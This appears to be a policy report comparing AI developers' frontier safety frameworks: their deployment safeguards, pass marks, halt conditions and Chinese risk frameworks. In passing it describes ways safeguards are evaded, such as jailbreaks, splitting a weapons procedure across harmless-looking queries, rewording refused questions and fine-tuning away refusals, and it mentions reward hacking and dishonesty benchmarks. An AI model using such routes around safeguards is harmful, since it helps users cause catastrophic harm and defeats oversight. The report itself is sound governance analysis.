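| Special domain, high impact | High risk | An impact assessment before launch, and safety evaluations that continue afterwards |
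| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Safety measures "suited to the service context", in place in advance |
| General domain, broad scope | Notable risk | The same, taking into account that people will use the service for diverse purposes |
| General domain, narrow scope | Low risk | Safety measures that fit the service's characteristics and context, then response and improvement after launch |

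Naver's matrix has no separate cell for a narrow general service with a high impact, but in the accompanying text Naver treats any general service with a high expected impact as a notable risk.

Three of the four cells in Naver's framework require safety measures that fit the context but give no examples. The fourth, for the most dangerous services, requires only an assessment. Naver presumably intends the assessment to lead to safeguards, and it uses its safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, but the framework doesn't include those standards. It also no longer includes the authorised-users rule or the 2024 instructions to withhold a system.

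Some of the measures ASF 2.0 adds are specific. Naver will give users a clearly recognisable notice when AI output could pass for real content and mislead them, and will provide channels for feedback. These measures protect users from deception but would do little to stop a user who wants to cause harm.

Naver's approach is defensible. A service that combines several models can carry risks that no single model has, and a list of safeguards written for one chatbot would soon be out of date. ASF 2.0 also covers unfair discrimination and economic loss, which Korean users are far more likely to encounter than a biological weapon. But Naver could keep the service-based structure and still publish, for each cell, a few measures it would always apply and the result a service must achieve.

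### Google's safety case and review

Google also tailors its safeguards to each use, but it specifies who must be convinced and roughly what evidence is needed. For a model that could help users cause harm, it follows a three-stage process.

1. Staff develop a set of safeguards and test them. The safeguards "may include" further safety training, account moderation, jailbreak detection, user verification and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Staff then write a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains. If the model has reached a critical capability level, they must add a safety case.
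2. Before external deployment, "the appropriate governance function" reviews the assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
3. After deployment, Google may update its safeguards and its reasoning, and any material change to the safety case goes back for review.

Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments used in safety cases: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards will prevent harm even if it has the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A model at Google's CBRN level has the ability by definition, and the worry is what its users will attempt, so the case for releasing it must rest almost entirely on the safeguards.

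That makes the evidence about safeguards very important. Google says the assessment could consider factors such as how often the model refuses, how well it withstands jailbreaks, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It could also consider whether a rival's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards, in which case Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

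This reasoning is sound for a single decision, since an attacker will choose the less protected model. But across an industry, it has the same weakness as Google's parity clause for security. Google leaves this factor out of the corresponding list for models that could accelerate AI research or escape human control, which suggests it sees some limit to the argument.

Google doesn't name the governance function or give a level of risk that the function must reject. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The framework also allows Google to skip the formal capability assessment before a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if the same function finds the remaining risk acceptable.

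In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered Google's alert threshold for cyber capability but had not reached any of the listed critical levels. Google responded by evaluating more often and speeding up its safeguards. The early part of Google's process therefore worked as intended, because this work started before the model became dangerous.

Version 3.1 extends the process to models at the lower tracked levels but does not require a safety case for them. For AI research and loss of control, the process also covers "high-risk" internal use, instead of the "large scale" internal use covered by version 3.0. The new wording can cover a small experiment with dangerous access, but Google must now judge the risk, which is harder to measure than scale, before it knows whether the process applies.

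### OpenAI's rule for choosing safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a method for choosing safeguards that comes closer to a test. In the text METR quotes, OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, it identifies safeguards that exist or that it should build, then a way to measure how well each safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold".

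For example, a user could plausibly work toward a biological weapon by splitting a laboratory procedure into many harmless-looking questions. OpenAI might respond with a monitor that reads a user's whole history instead of single prompts. It could measure the share of red-team attempts the monitor catches and set a threshold of 95%. These details are invented, but the rule requires OpenAI to decide on similar ones for each safeguard.

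This is close to what Stelling and colleagues recommend. They argue that developers should pair each risk threshold with a measurable safeguard threshold and explain why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the risk tolerable. OpenAI's rule creates a safeguard threshold but leaves its value open, so a company could follow the procedure equally well by choosing 60% or 99%.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The efficacy thresholds therefore inform that decision, and the passages that METR quotes don't automatically bar release when safeguards miss a threshold.

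Without changing the rule, OpenAI could let outsiders check compliance by publishing its chosen measurements and thresholds before each release. It might reasonably withhold some details, since attackers can learn what a monitor misses from a precise account of what it catches. Publishing a pass mark and a description of the test would reveal much less.

### Lists at Microsoft, Amazon and others

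The most useful part of Microsoft's deployment clause is the outcome it specifies. Microsoft applies "state-of-the-art" safeguards so that the model's risk level "remains at medium" once they are in place. For CBRN weapons, it defines a medium-risk model as one that gives some help to an expert with a PhD in a related field who is working on a known threat. With safeguards in place, a Microsoft model should therefore not meaningfully help a science graduate make such a weapon.

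Microsoft can check this by repeating its capability assessment on the protected model, provided that the testers try hard to get past the safeguards. A model that politely refuses every direct question would look safe in a simple test even if a common jailbreak unlocked everything. The framework gives examples of the safeguards Microsoft uses:

- It trains models to refuse requests for harmful information about the tracked capabilities.
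- It documents each model's limits and prohibited uses for customers.
- It monitors for abuse, in some cases by automatically reading the model's written reasoning.
- It may release a novel or advanced model to trusted users first, and study how they use it.

Meta sets the same kind of target in less detail. At both its High and Critical levels, it must apply mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate, though at Critical only "to the extent possible."

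If its evaluations find a critical capability, Amazon promises to add safeguards that prevent users from eliciting it, and then to evaluate the model again with those safeguards in place. As with security, Amazon describes its current practices in detail but doesn't specify what it would add if a model crossed a threshold. It currently removes unsafe material from training data, trains models towards its safety objectives, filters prompts and answers, makes models resistant to harmful fine-tuning (further training by a customer), and has procedures for fixing reported jailbreaks.

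Amazon discovers that a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, after the model has already been trained on the data. Cleaning the data at that point could help the next model, but for the current one Amazon would have to retrain or rely on the later measures.

NVIDIA's clause also focuses on fine-tuning. The company will restrict customers from freely fine-tuning frontier models without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models. The measure is narrow but concrete, and it matters because fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often. Before it makes a model widely available, Magic requires safeguards that aim to disable a dangerous capability. It gives two examples, refusal training and output monitoring, and planned to publish the full set later.

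The law does little to restrict how developers state their safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to use safeguards that are appropriate and sufficiently robust to attacks such as jailbreaks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they apply mitigations, how they review whether these are adequate before deployment, and how they use third parties to assess effectiveness. A developer could meet the bill's requirement with a process, a rule or a list.

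### xAI's pass marks

xAI is the only one of these developers to publish numbers for its safeguards. The version of its Risk Management Framework that METR quotes has two criteria for deploying a system:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.
- It must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure.

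METR published these quotations in December 2025. Whether xAI still applies the same marks is unconfirmed.

With numbers like these, a company can't excuse a missed criterion by arguing about what "appropriate" means. If xAI released a model that answered 8% of the restricted queries, it would have missed its own criterion. Staff who wanted to delay a release could also cite the figure.

Meeting the biology mark shows only that a model usually refused a particular set of questions under particular test conditions. The clause doesn't specify whether the testers tried jailbreaks. A model could refuse nearly every plain question and still answer when a user repeatedly rewords them.

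Users can also keep asking. If each restricted query had an independent 5% chance of being answered, a user would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer after 14 queries, and about a 90% chance after 45. Real refusals are not independent, since a model may refuse one question every time and always answer another. In that case the average refusal rate matters less than which questions get answered, because a model that refuses 95% of restricted queries could still answer the one about the hardest step.

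xAI partly addresses this elsewhere in its framework. It works with outside experts to identify the "bottlenecks" in a harmful project, the steps that most amateurs can't complete, and puts several layers of safeguards around them. A pass mark for those steps alone would be more informative than a single mark for the whole benchmark.

The quoted clause also specifies neither the number of queries nor a margin for error, so a model could pass by chance. If the benchmark had 100 restricted queries, a model would pass by answering four or fewer. A model that would answer 8% of such queries in the long run would still pass about one time in eleven.

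Outsiders can't repeat the biology test because its benchmark is internal, but they can run MASK, so the honesty criterion is easier to check. That criterion is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 out of 100 cases would pass. It also addresses loss of control more than misuse, so it wouldn't stop a model from honestly telling a user how to make a weapon.

Neither threshold becomes stricter as models improve. Letting through one answer in 20 may be harmless if the model offers little more than a textbook does, but serious if it can guide a novice through laboratory work. xAI planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks, but the same percentage would still allow more harm from a more capable model.

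### Anthropic's old standard and current commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the fullest deployment standard of any document here. A model above the relevant threshold had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and Anthropic had to demonstrate this in seven areas:

- It would map the ways in which someone could catastrophically misuse the system.
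- It would build several layers of defence, so that one could catch what another missed.
- Red-teamers would show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe.
- Anthropic would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk.
- It would state in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk.
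- It would set criteria for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and would protect that version by other means.
- It would document how the model met the same criteria on a partner's platform.

Anthropic's duty to specify evidence in advance resembles OpenAI's efficacy threshold, except that it applied to the whole running system. Specifying evidence early is useful because a company that picks its evidence after launch can usually find some that looks reassuring. Anthropic didn't publish the evidence or define "consistently" in the policy, so an outsider could check whether it had done the work but not whether its standard was demanding.

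For a model already in service, Anthropic's 2026 commitment to maintain or improve its existing protections may be as protective as the old standard, and perhaps harder to evade, since removing a safeguard that users and researchers know about would be a visible breach. But the commitment depends on protections already being in place, so it gives little guidance about a new kind of danger. The old seven areas would at least have provided a structure for addressing one.

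### The deployed model in the running example

Suppose the developer wants to put the model from the running example into a public chatbot.

G42 would need at least level 2 safeguards, since that level mentions advice on CBRN weapons. It would run real-time monitoring and prompt filters, and have to satisfy itself that a determined user could not reliably bypass them. There is also a good argument for level 3, because that level is for models approaching a significant threshold and this one has already met G42's biological threshold. In that case the safeguards would have to resist sophisticated jailbreaks, and G42 might release the model in phases.

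Under Naver's 2024 matrix, a public chatbot is a general-purpose system, and a finding that it can help make a weapon points to a high need for guardrails. Naver would have to restrict that capability before releasing the model. If Naver turned the model into a specialist biology tool and judged the need for guardrails to be low, it could give access to authorised users only, but a low need is hard to argue for a model with this capability.

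Under Naver's ASF 2.0, the safeguards a model needs depend on how it is used. A broad general assistant would be a notable risk and would need measures suited to its context. A shopping agent built on the same model might count as narrow and low-risk, so Naver would rely more on fixing problems after launch. That would be a mistake if a user could get the agent to discuss pathogens, and the assessment would have to examine the underlying model to find this out.

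OpenAI would classify the model as High and list the routes to harm, such as direct questions, jailbreaks and requests for a procedure split across several accounts. It would need safeguards for each route, with a measurement and an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. The Safety Advisory Group would review the results before the company's leadership decided whether to deploy the model.

xAI would run its restricted queries. If the model answered fewer than 1 in 20, it would meet the biology criterion, however much help the other evaluation had found. xAI's bottleneck approach should lead it to add safeguards around the steps where the novice had benefited, but the published number would be the same as for a much weaker model.

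### Grades for the deployment clauses

The table grades each document by the most specific deployment safeguard or procedure it requires, and notes where measures are only examples. Only xAI's document gets the top grade, for its honesty criterion. Its biology criterion doesn't qualify for that grade because outsiders don't have the benchmark.

| Document | Grade | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Outcome statement, with sample measures | No test for "reliably" or "sophisticated" |
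| Naver, 2024 framework | Named measure: authorised users only | No stated point at which the need for guardrails becomes high |
| Naver, ASF 2.0 | General pledge, with named assessments | Measures need only suit the service context |
| Google, version 3.1 | Named measure: risk assessment, safety case and review | No stated level of acceptable risk; safeguards are examples |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Named measure: an efficacy threshold for each safeguard | OpenAI chooses the thresholds case by case |
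| Microsoft | Outcome statement, with example measures | Depends on how hard testers try to defeat the safeguards |
| Amazon | Outcome statement; named measures as current practice | Unclear what a threshold adds to current practice |
| Meta | Outcome statement | "To the extent possible" at Critical |
| Magic | Outcome statement, with example measures | Full set of safeguards deferred |
| NVIDIA | Named measure: limits on fine-tuning | Covers one route to misuse |
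| xAI | Testable requirement for honesty; numerical mark for biology | Biology benchmark is internal; current status unconfirmed |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Named measure, with an outcome statement | No figure for "consistently" |
| Anthropic, 2026 versions | General pledge, with existing protections as a floor | Little guidance for new kinds of danger |

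## When a developer must stop deployment or development

A halt condition specifies what a developer must do if it can't build the safeguards its framework requires, or doesn't have them ready when a model needs them. This is probably the hardest promise for a company to keep, because a halted model brings in no revenue while competitors keep training theirs.

In its December 2025 comparison, METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. The clauses behind those counts vary a great deal in strength. NVIDIA's mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", with no indication of when that would be. Four questions bring out the differences:

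- What triggers the halt?
- What must stop?
- What exceptions apply?
- What allows work to resume?

The conditions for resuming matter as much as the trigger for stopping. A halt could last an afternoon if the company only has to choose its safeguards before restarting, or months if it must first show that they work.

### G42's two-part rule

If G42 can't achieve the deployment level a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't achieve the security level, it must pause "further capabilities development of the model".

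Splitting the rule this way makes sense. Weak filters are dangerous only when users can reach the model, so the remedy is to limit access. Weak security gets more dangerous as training continues, because the weights become more valuable to a thief.

G42 sets no minimum for what counts as "restricted", so almost any limit would qualify. It could withhold the model altogether, sell it only to verified customers, block questions about pathogens, or leave out one country. Its promise at launch to "limit deployment" suggests that it has partial release in mind. Partial release can be a good safeguard, since twenty vetted laboratories are much easier to monitor than the public.

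"Paused" is clearer, but the pause applies to the model in question, and G42 could read it as permission to start training a successor. A pause also does not protect the existing weights from theft, and G42 could keep selling access to the model because a security failure triggers no limit on deployment.

The rule applies only when G42 "cannot" achieve a level, so it does not apply just because G42 has yet to achieve that level. A security team six months from finishing its work could argue that the level is achievable and that training should continue.

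G42 also presumes that a model is below the threshold if it scores lower on relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have placed definitively below the threshold. This saves a smaller developer a lot of expensive testing. However, if the evaluators were wrong about the outside model, G42 would repeat their mistake and would not apply the halt rule.

G42 lists no exceptions and doesn't specify what ends a halt, although reaching the required safeguard level presumably would. Its Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance and investigates breaches.

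### Orders to stop at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft's halt clause is the broadest. If Microsoft identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause both development and deployment. The clause isn't limited to a particular risk level and has no exceptions.

Microsoft doesn't define "sufficiently" in the clause, but its deployment target is medium risk once safeguards are in place, so a model that still tests as High with every safeguard running should trigger the pause. The condition for resuming work, that "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", is vaguer, and Microsoft doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met.

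Meta has a separate instruction for each of its upper risk levels. If a model significantly helps someone carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios without fully enabling it, the model is High and the instruction is "Do not release". If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment, the model is Critical and the instruction is "Stop development".

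Behind the Critical instruction is a four-step process:

1. Meta pauses development and tries to reduce the risk to moderate.
2. It examines whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. A group that could design a pathogen might be unable to produce it in quantity, for example.
3. If such barriers exist, Meta adds new threat scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again.
4. If they don't, Meta develops the model no further until it has identified adequate mitigations.

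The third step could end the halt without any new safeguard, because the new assessment could put the model at a lower level. That would be justified if the barriers were real. But Meta would be rewriting its scenarios while it had a valuable model on hold, which could bias its judgment of them.

The word "uniquely" is another limit, because Meta could argue that its model isn't Critical if a competitor's model already enables the same scenario. Meta may have changed these instructions since METR quoted them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

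OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt only at Critical capability, where OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

Read together, two passages in OpenAI's framework require it to decide what safeguards would be safe enough before it resumes developing a Critical model, and to have them in place while it trains. The halt clause states only the first condition, so read alone it lets OpenAI resume once it has written the standard down. Another passage adds the second by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of a Critical model during development. The halt clause would be clearer if it stated both conditions.

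The scope of "further development" is also uncertain. It could mean more training of the Critical model, more training of any model that might reach the same level, or all of the company's frontier work. The clause also doesn't specify whether a model counts as having reached Critical when the developer cannot rule it out. This became a practical question in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

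When a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI withholds deployment until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The company's leadership can end the halt by accepting the remaining risk. OpenAI could also invoke its clause on less careful rivals, which would lower the standard a halted model must meet.

### Conditions on release at Amazon, xAI and Google

Amazon's commitment covers only deployment. The company retests a dangerous model with safeguards in place, and if the safeguards don't adequately reduce the risk, it won't deploy the model until it has "identified and implemented appropriate additional safeguards". Because Amazon must implement the safeguards, its condition for resuming is stronger than Meta's, which requires only that Meta has identified adequate mitigations.

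Amazon's remedy for a security failure is the same as for a failure of its filters: it doesn't deploy the model. This protects the public from bad filters but does little about weak security, because the weights of an unreleased model can still be stolen. Under the wording METR quotes, Amazon could continue training a model it knew it couldn't protect.

xAI's pass marks work as halt conditions too, although xAI calls them "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. If a model misses either mark, xAI should not deploy it until it passes. Nothing in the quoted criteria would stop xAI from developing it further.

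Google gives no explicit order to stop in the passages that set out its decisions on risk. It lists the conditions under which it will deem a model's risk acceptable, and the reader has to infer the rest. For a model that has reached a misuse threshold, there are two:

- Deployment safeguards have brought the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google requires this only for external deployment.
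- Security has reached the recommended level, or Google accepts it on one of its other grounds, such as parity with comparable models.

Only the security condition applies to further development. Google could therefore keep training a model and using it internally without working safeguards against misuse, if the model's weights were secure enough. This split is similar to G42's and follows the same logic.

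Google states that risk is acceptable "if" certain conditions hold, but this doesn't strictly make it unacceptable when they fail. The 2026 text, version 3.1, is slightly tighter than version 3.0, which introduced the conditions with "if, for example". Google dropped "for example" in the newer version.

Google allows external deployment "only" after a model passes its governance review, and in some cases requires the same review before internal use. A refusal would keep the model from customers, which amounts to halting deployment, though Google does not call it that.

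Other parts of Google's process lead more to adjustment than to stopping. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards, but it may include moving the alert threshold if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. If Google finds an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, it "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities.

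Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree that they "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they themselves determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, signatories must fix the problem before they go on. California's Senate Bill 53 is weaker on this point because it doesn't order developers to stop.

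The coding start-up Magic must have a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models exceed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. If the evaluations aren't adequate by then, it halts further model development until they are ready. This trigger is unusual because most other halt clauses depend on a developer discovering a danger, so a company that tested badly could avoid them. Magic is less firm about the dangers themselves, for which it would delay or pause development only "in the worst case".

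### Anthropic's old pause rule and its replacement

Of the frameworks here, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, had the most detailed rule on stopping deployment or development. It applied when a model required the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't implement them immediately.

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures. These had to give "the same level of assurance" as the full standard. Anthropic might block some of the model's responses, for instance, or move the weights to an isolated network.
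2. If interim measures weren't enough for deployment, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It could bring the model back once it met the deployment standard.
3. If they weren't enough for security, Anthropic would delete the model's weights.
4. Anthropic would also monitor models in pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. If one became as capable as the model it couldn't secure, or more so, Anthropic would pause training until the security standard was in place and it had established that the standard was sufficient.

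Anthropic's rule covered cases that G42's leaves open. It applied to existing weights and to successor models, and it allowed Anthropic to resume only once the company had met a standard, not when it had merely chosen one. The main exception, for interim measures, was narrow on paper because they had to be as protective as the safeguards they replaced, but two people inside the company decided whether they were.

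Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following its own recommendations for the industry. In an appendix, it makes commitments that depend on what competitors do and are meant to keep it in line with the recommendations where it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps this wording.

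Anthropic's condition for pausing used to depend on its own safeguards, but its new commitments depend on what its rivals do and how confident Anthropic is about that. Outsiders would find both of these much harder to check.

Anthropic can still decide to stop. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how it decided whether to continue development and deployment, and whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. The reports will also address gaps between Anthropic's own measures and its recommendations for the industry. Readers should learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than before, but the explanation will come after the decision, whereas the old policy set a rule in advance.

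Anthropic's triggers have become more precise. In version 3.0 of its framework, the threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. This makes it easier to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, but crossing it no longer requires an unconditional pause.

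In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Evaluations had often left it unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, so the company had a weak case for persuading others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The safeguards for more advanced models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

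The third reason is the strongest. A company that promises to pause until it achieves something impossible is promising to pause indefinitely. Anthropic was right to reject the alternative, which was to define the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

The first reason for giving up the pause is weaker, because Anthropic was already applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution when results were uncertain and could have kept doing so.

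None of the three explains why Anthropic had to drop the pause at every level. Anthropic says it implemented the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It could have kept an unconditional halt for models that need those safeguards and made the commitment depend on competitors only at higher levels. The 2026 policy partly does this by promising to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but the plan for that threshold states no consequence if they fail.

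These halt clauses are also voluntary, so any of these companies can change its clause before having to obey it. Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, and OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast.

### Naver's missing instruction

Naver's 2024 matrix restricted the deployment, but not the development, of systems with a high need for guardrails. Staff had to "withhold deployment until additional safety measures are taken" for a general-purpose system, and could not deploy a special-purpose one at all. Naver wrote that the special-purpose case might arise "in theory", so it doesn't seem to have expected to apply that ban often.

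The condition for resuming, that safeguards had "proven effective", was fairly demanding. The web version that Naver (2024) posted that August contains the same orders.

The July 2026 matrix contains no instruction to withhold anything. It does require some assessments and safety measures before launch, so a team that skipped them would violate the framework. But it doesn't specify what a team should do if it completes them and gets a bad result.

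The gap is clearest in the passage on safety evaluations in Naver (2026), which doesn't state what happens to a service that fails. It reads, "Based on the results, we determine whether the service meets our safety standards," and then moves on to evaluations after launch. Naver's board has the final say on AI safety matters and could presumably block a launch, but the framework doesn't require it to.

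It is unclear whether the 2024 orders still apply. In ASF 2.0, Naver calls the earlier framework "ASF Beta" and describes the new one as its response to changes in services, models and regulation, which suggests that the new framework replaces the old. But the PDF of the 2024 framework names as its manager the AI Safety Center, which Naver founded in March 2026, so someone updated the document that month or later. The update was incomplete, since the governance section still describes the older Future AI Center.

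Neither document makes clear whether ASF 2.0 replaces the 2024 framework. It probably does, since companies rarely keep a beta in force alongside its successor. If Naver instead intends the 2024 rules to cover models and the 2026 rules to cover services, the requirement to withhold deployment still applies, and Naver could confirm this with one sentence in ASF 2.0.

### If the safeguards fail in the running example

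Suppose the developer in the running example can't stop users from getting weapons help through jailbreaks and can't secure the model's weights to the level its framework requires.

G42 would have to restrict deployment of the model and pause development of its capabilities. It could still offer the model to a limited group of customers, and it would have no stated duty to delete the weights or stop work on other models.

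Under Naver's 2024 matrix, Naver could not deploy a public chatbot built on the model until it had working safeguards. If Naver classed the system as a specialist biology tool with a high need for guardrails, it could not deploy the system at all. Development could continue in both cases. Under ASF 2.0, if the chatbot's safety measures failed an evaluation, Naver could conclude that the service didn't meet its standards, and Naver's managers and board would decide what to do next.

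OpenAI could not deploy the model, which counts as High, until it had sufficiently minimised the risk or its leadership had accepted the remaining risk. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to stop training the model. Its framework requires security controls during the development of High models, so training without those controls would breach it, but the requirement to halt development applies only at the Critical level.

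Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if interim measures fell short, the company would have had to keep the model out of service, delete its weights and pause training of any model at least as capable. Under the 2026 policy, the same shortfall would break Anthropic's promise to maintain protections, and its Risk Report would have to address the gap. Any duty to stop would come from the commitments that depend on its competitors.

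Of the other developers, Microsoft would have the simplest instruction, which is to pause both development and deployment.

### The halt clauses compared

On the four-grade scale, an order to pause or withhold is a named measure because it identifies an action. None of the orders to halt development is a testable requirement. Outsiders can run Magic's benchmark, but they would still have to rely on Magic's judgment of whether its evaluations were "adequate". xAI's honesty threshold is the only deployment condition with a public test and a pass mark.

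| Document | What triggers a halt | What must stop | Exceptions | What allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | A required deployment or security level "cannot be achieved" | Deployment, which G42 must restrict; capability development of the model, if security falls short | None stated | Not stated |
| Naver, 2024 framework | High need for guardrails | Deployment | None stated | Effective safeguards, for general-purpose systems only |
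| Naver, ASF 2.0 | None stated | Nothing stated | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High risk not sufficiently minimised; Critical capability without specified safeguards | Deployment at High; further development at Critical | Leadership may accept remaining risk; safeguards may change if a rival's are weaker | Risk sufficiently minimised at High; safeguards specified at Critical |
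| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | None stated | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" |
| Meta, as quoted in December 2025 | High risk; Critical risk that it cannot mitigate | Release at High; development at Critical | New assessment if other barriers exist | Risk reduced to moderate at High; adequate mitigations identified at Critical |
| Amazon | Safeguards fail to reduce the risk adequately | Deployment | None stated | Additional safeguards identified and implemented |
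| Google, version 3.1 | Governance function does not accept the remaining risk | External deployment and some internal use, by implication | Security may match comparable models; benefits of open release | Governance function accepts the risk |
| xAI | Model misses a pass mark | Deployment, by implication | None stated | Model meets the mark |
| Magic | Inadequate evaluations after a benchmark score; a capability past a "red line" | Further development | For red lines, a pause only "in the worst case" | Evaluations ready; danger mitigated or contained |
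| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3 safeguards not in place | Deployment of the model; training of comparable models, if security falls short | Interim measures with equal assurance | Standard met |
| Anthropic, 2026 versions | No unilateral trigger | Nothing unilaterally | Further commitments depend on competitors | Not applicable to a unilateral halt |

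## What Chinese documents require

None of the twelve policies that METR compared comes from a Chinese company. China does have documents about severe AI risks, but few come from the companies that would have to apply the safeguards. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that trains its own models, wrote a framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. China's AI Industry Alliance drew up a list of commitments for companies to sign.

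### Companies without a framework

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, although Z.ai had promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu.

There is no sign that any large Chinese developer has published one since. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* ran headlines about a new safety department at ByteDance, Moonshot AI's efforts to curb cyber offence with its Kimi models, and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing the task as intended. None of its headlines through the end of that month announced a framework from these three companies, or from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu. One of them could have published a framework quietly, but the first from a Chinese company would have been big news for this newsletter.

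The steps in those headlines are not a framework, because a company can close a department or loosen a filter without breaking any published promise. They may well make the models safer, though.

Unfamiliarity with the idea is an unlikely explanation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and keeping the option to roll a system back or shut it down. It also recommends that outsiders be able to check safety commitments and track them over time. However, the report does not represent any institution's position, so contributing to it does not mean that any of the four companies has accepted its recommendations.

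Baidu and Alibaba Cloud have also helped draft a generative AI safety standard for TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that a standards roadmap reflects growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models.

### The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. Its six parts cover risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

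The thresholds come in pairs. A red line marks an outcome that the framework defines as unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 has separate red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

Google's alert thresholds also give early warning, but crossing one leads first to a response plan and not directly to new safeguards.

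Assessors consider three factors together when they judge a model's risk:

- The deployment environment is where the model runs and under what constraints, including who uses it, which regulations apply and how much oversight is possible.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a malicious user, a misaligned model or an employee's mistake.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. Assessors look especially at "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

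A test score alone therefore doesn't settle how risky a model is. A model that can troubleshoot difficult laboratory procedures might pose little risk inside one hospital's closed system and much more as a public chatbot that people can use anonymously. Considering how the model will be used is sensible, but it makes the result harder to check, because two careful assessors could agree on the test score and still disagree about how many people would try to misuse the chatbot.

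### What each zone requires

The two lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what each zone meant when the laboratory first applied the framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to version 2.0, describes the zones in slightly different words.

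| Zone | Description in July 2025 | Description in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Safe to deploy with standard measures |
| Yellow | Strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment | Enhanced safeguards and authorisation |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development and deployment |

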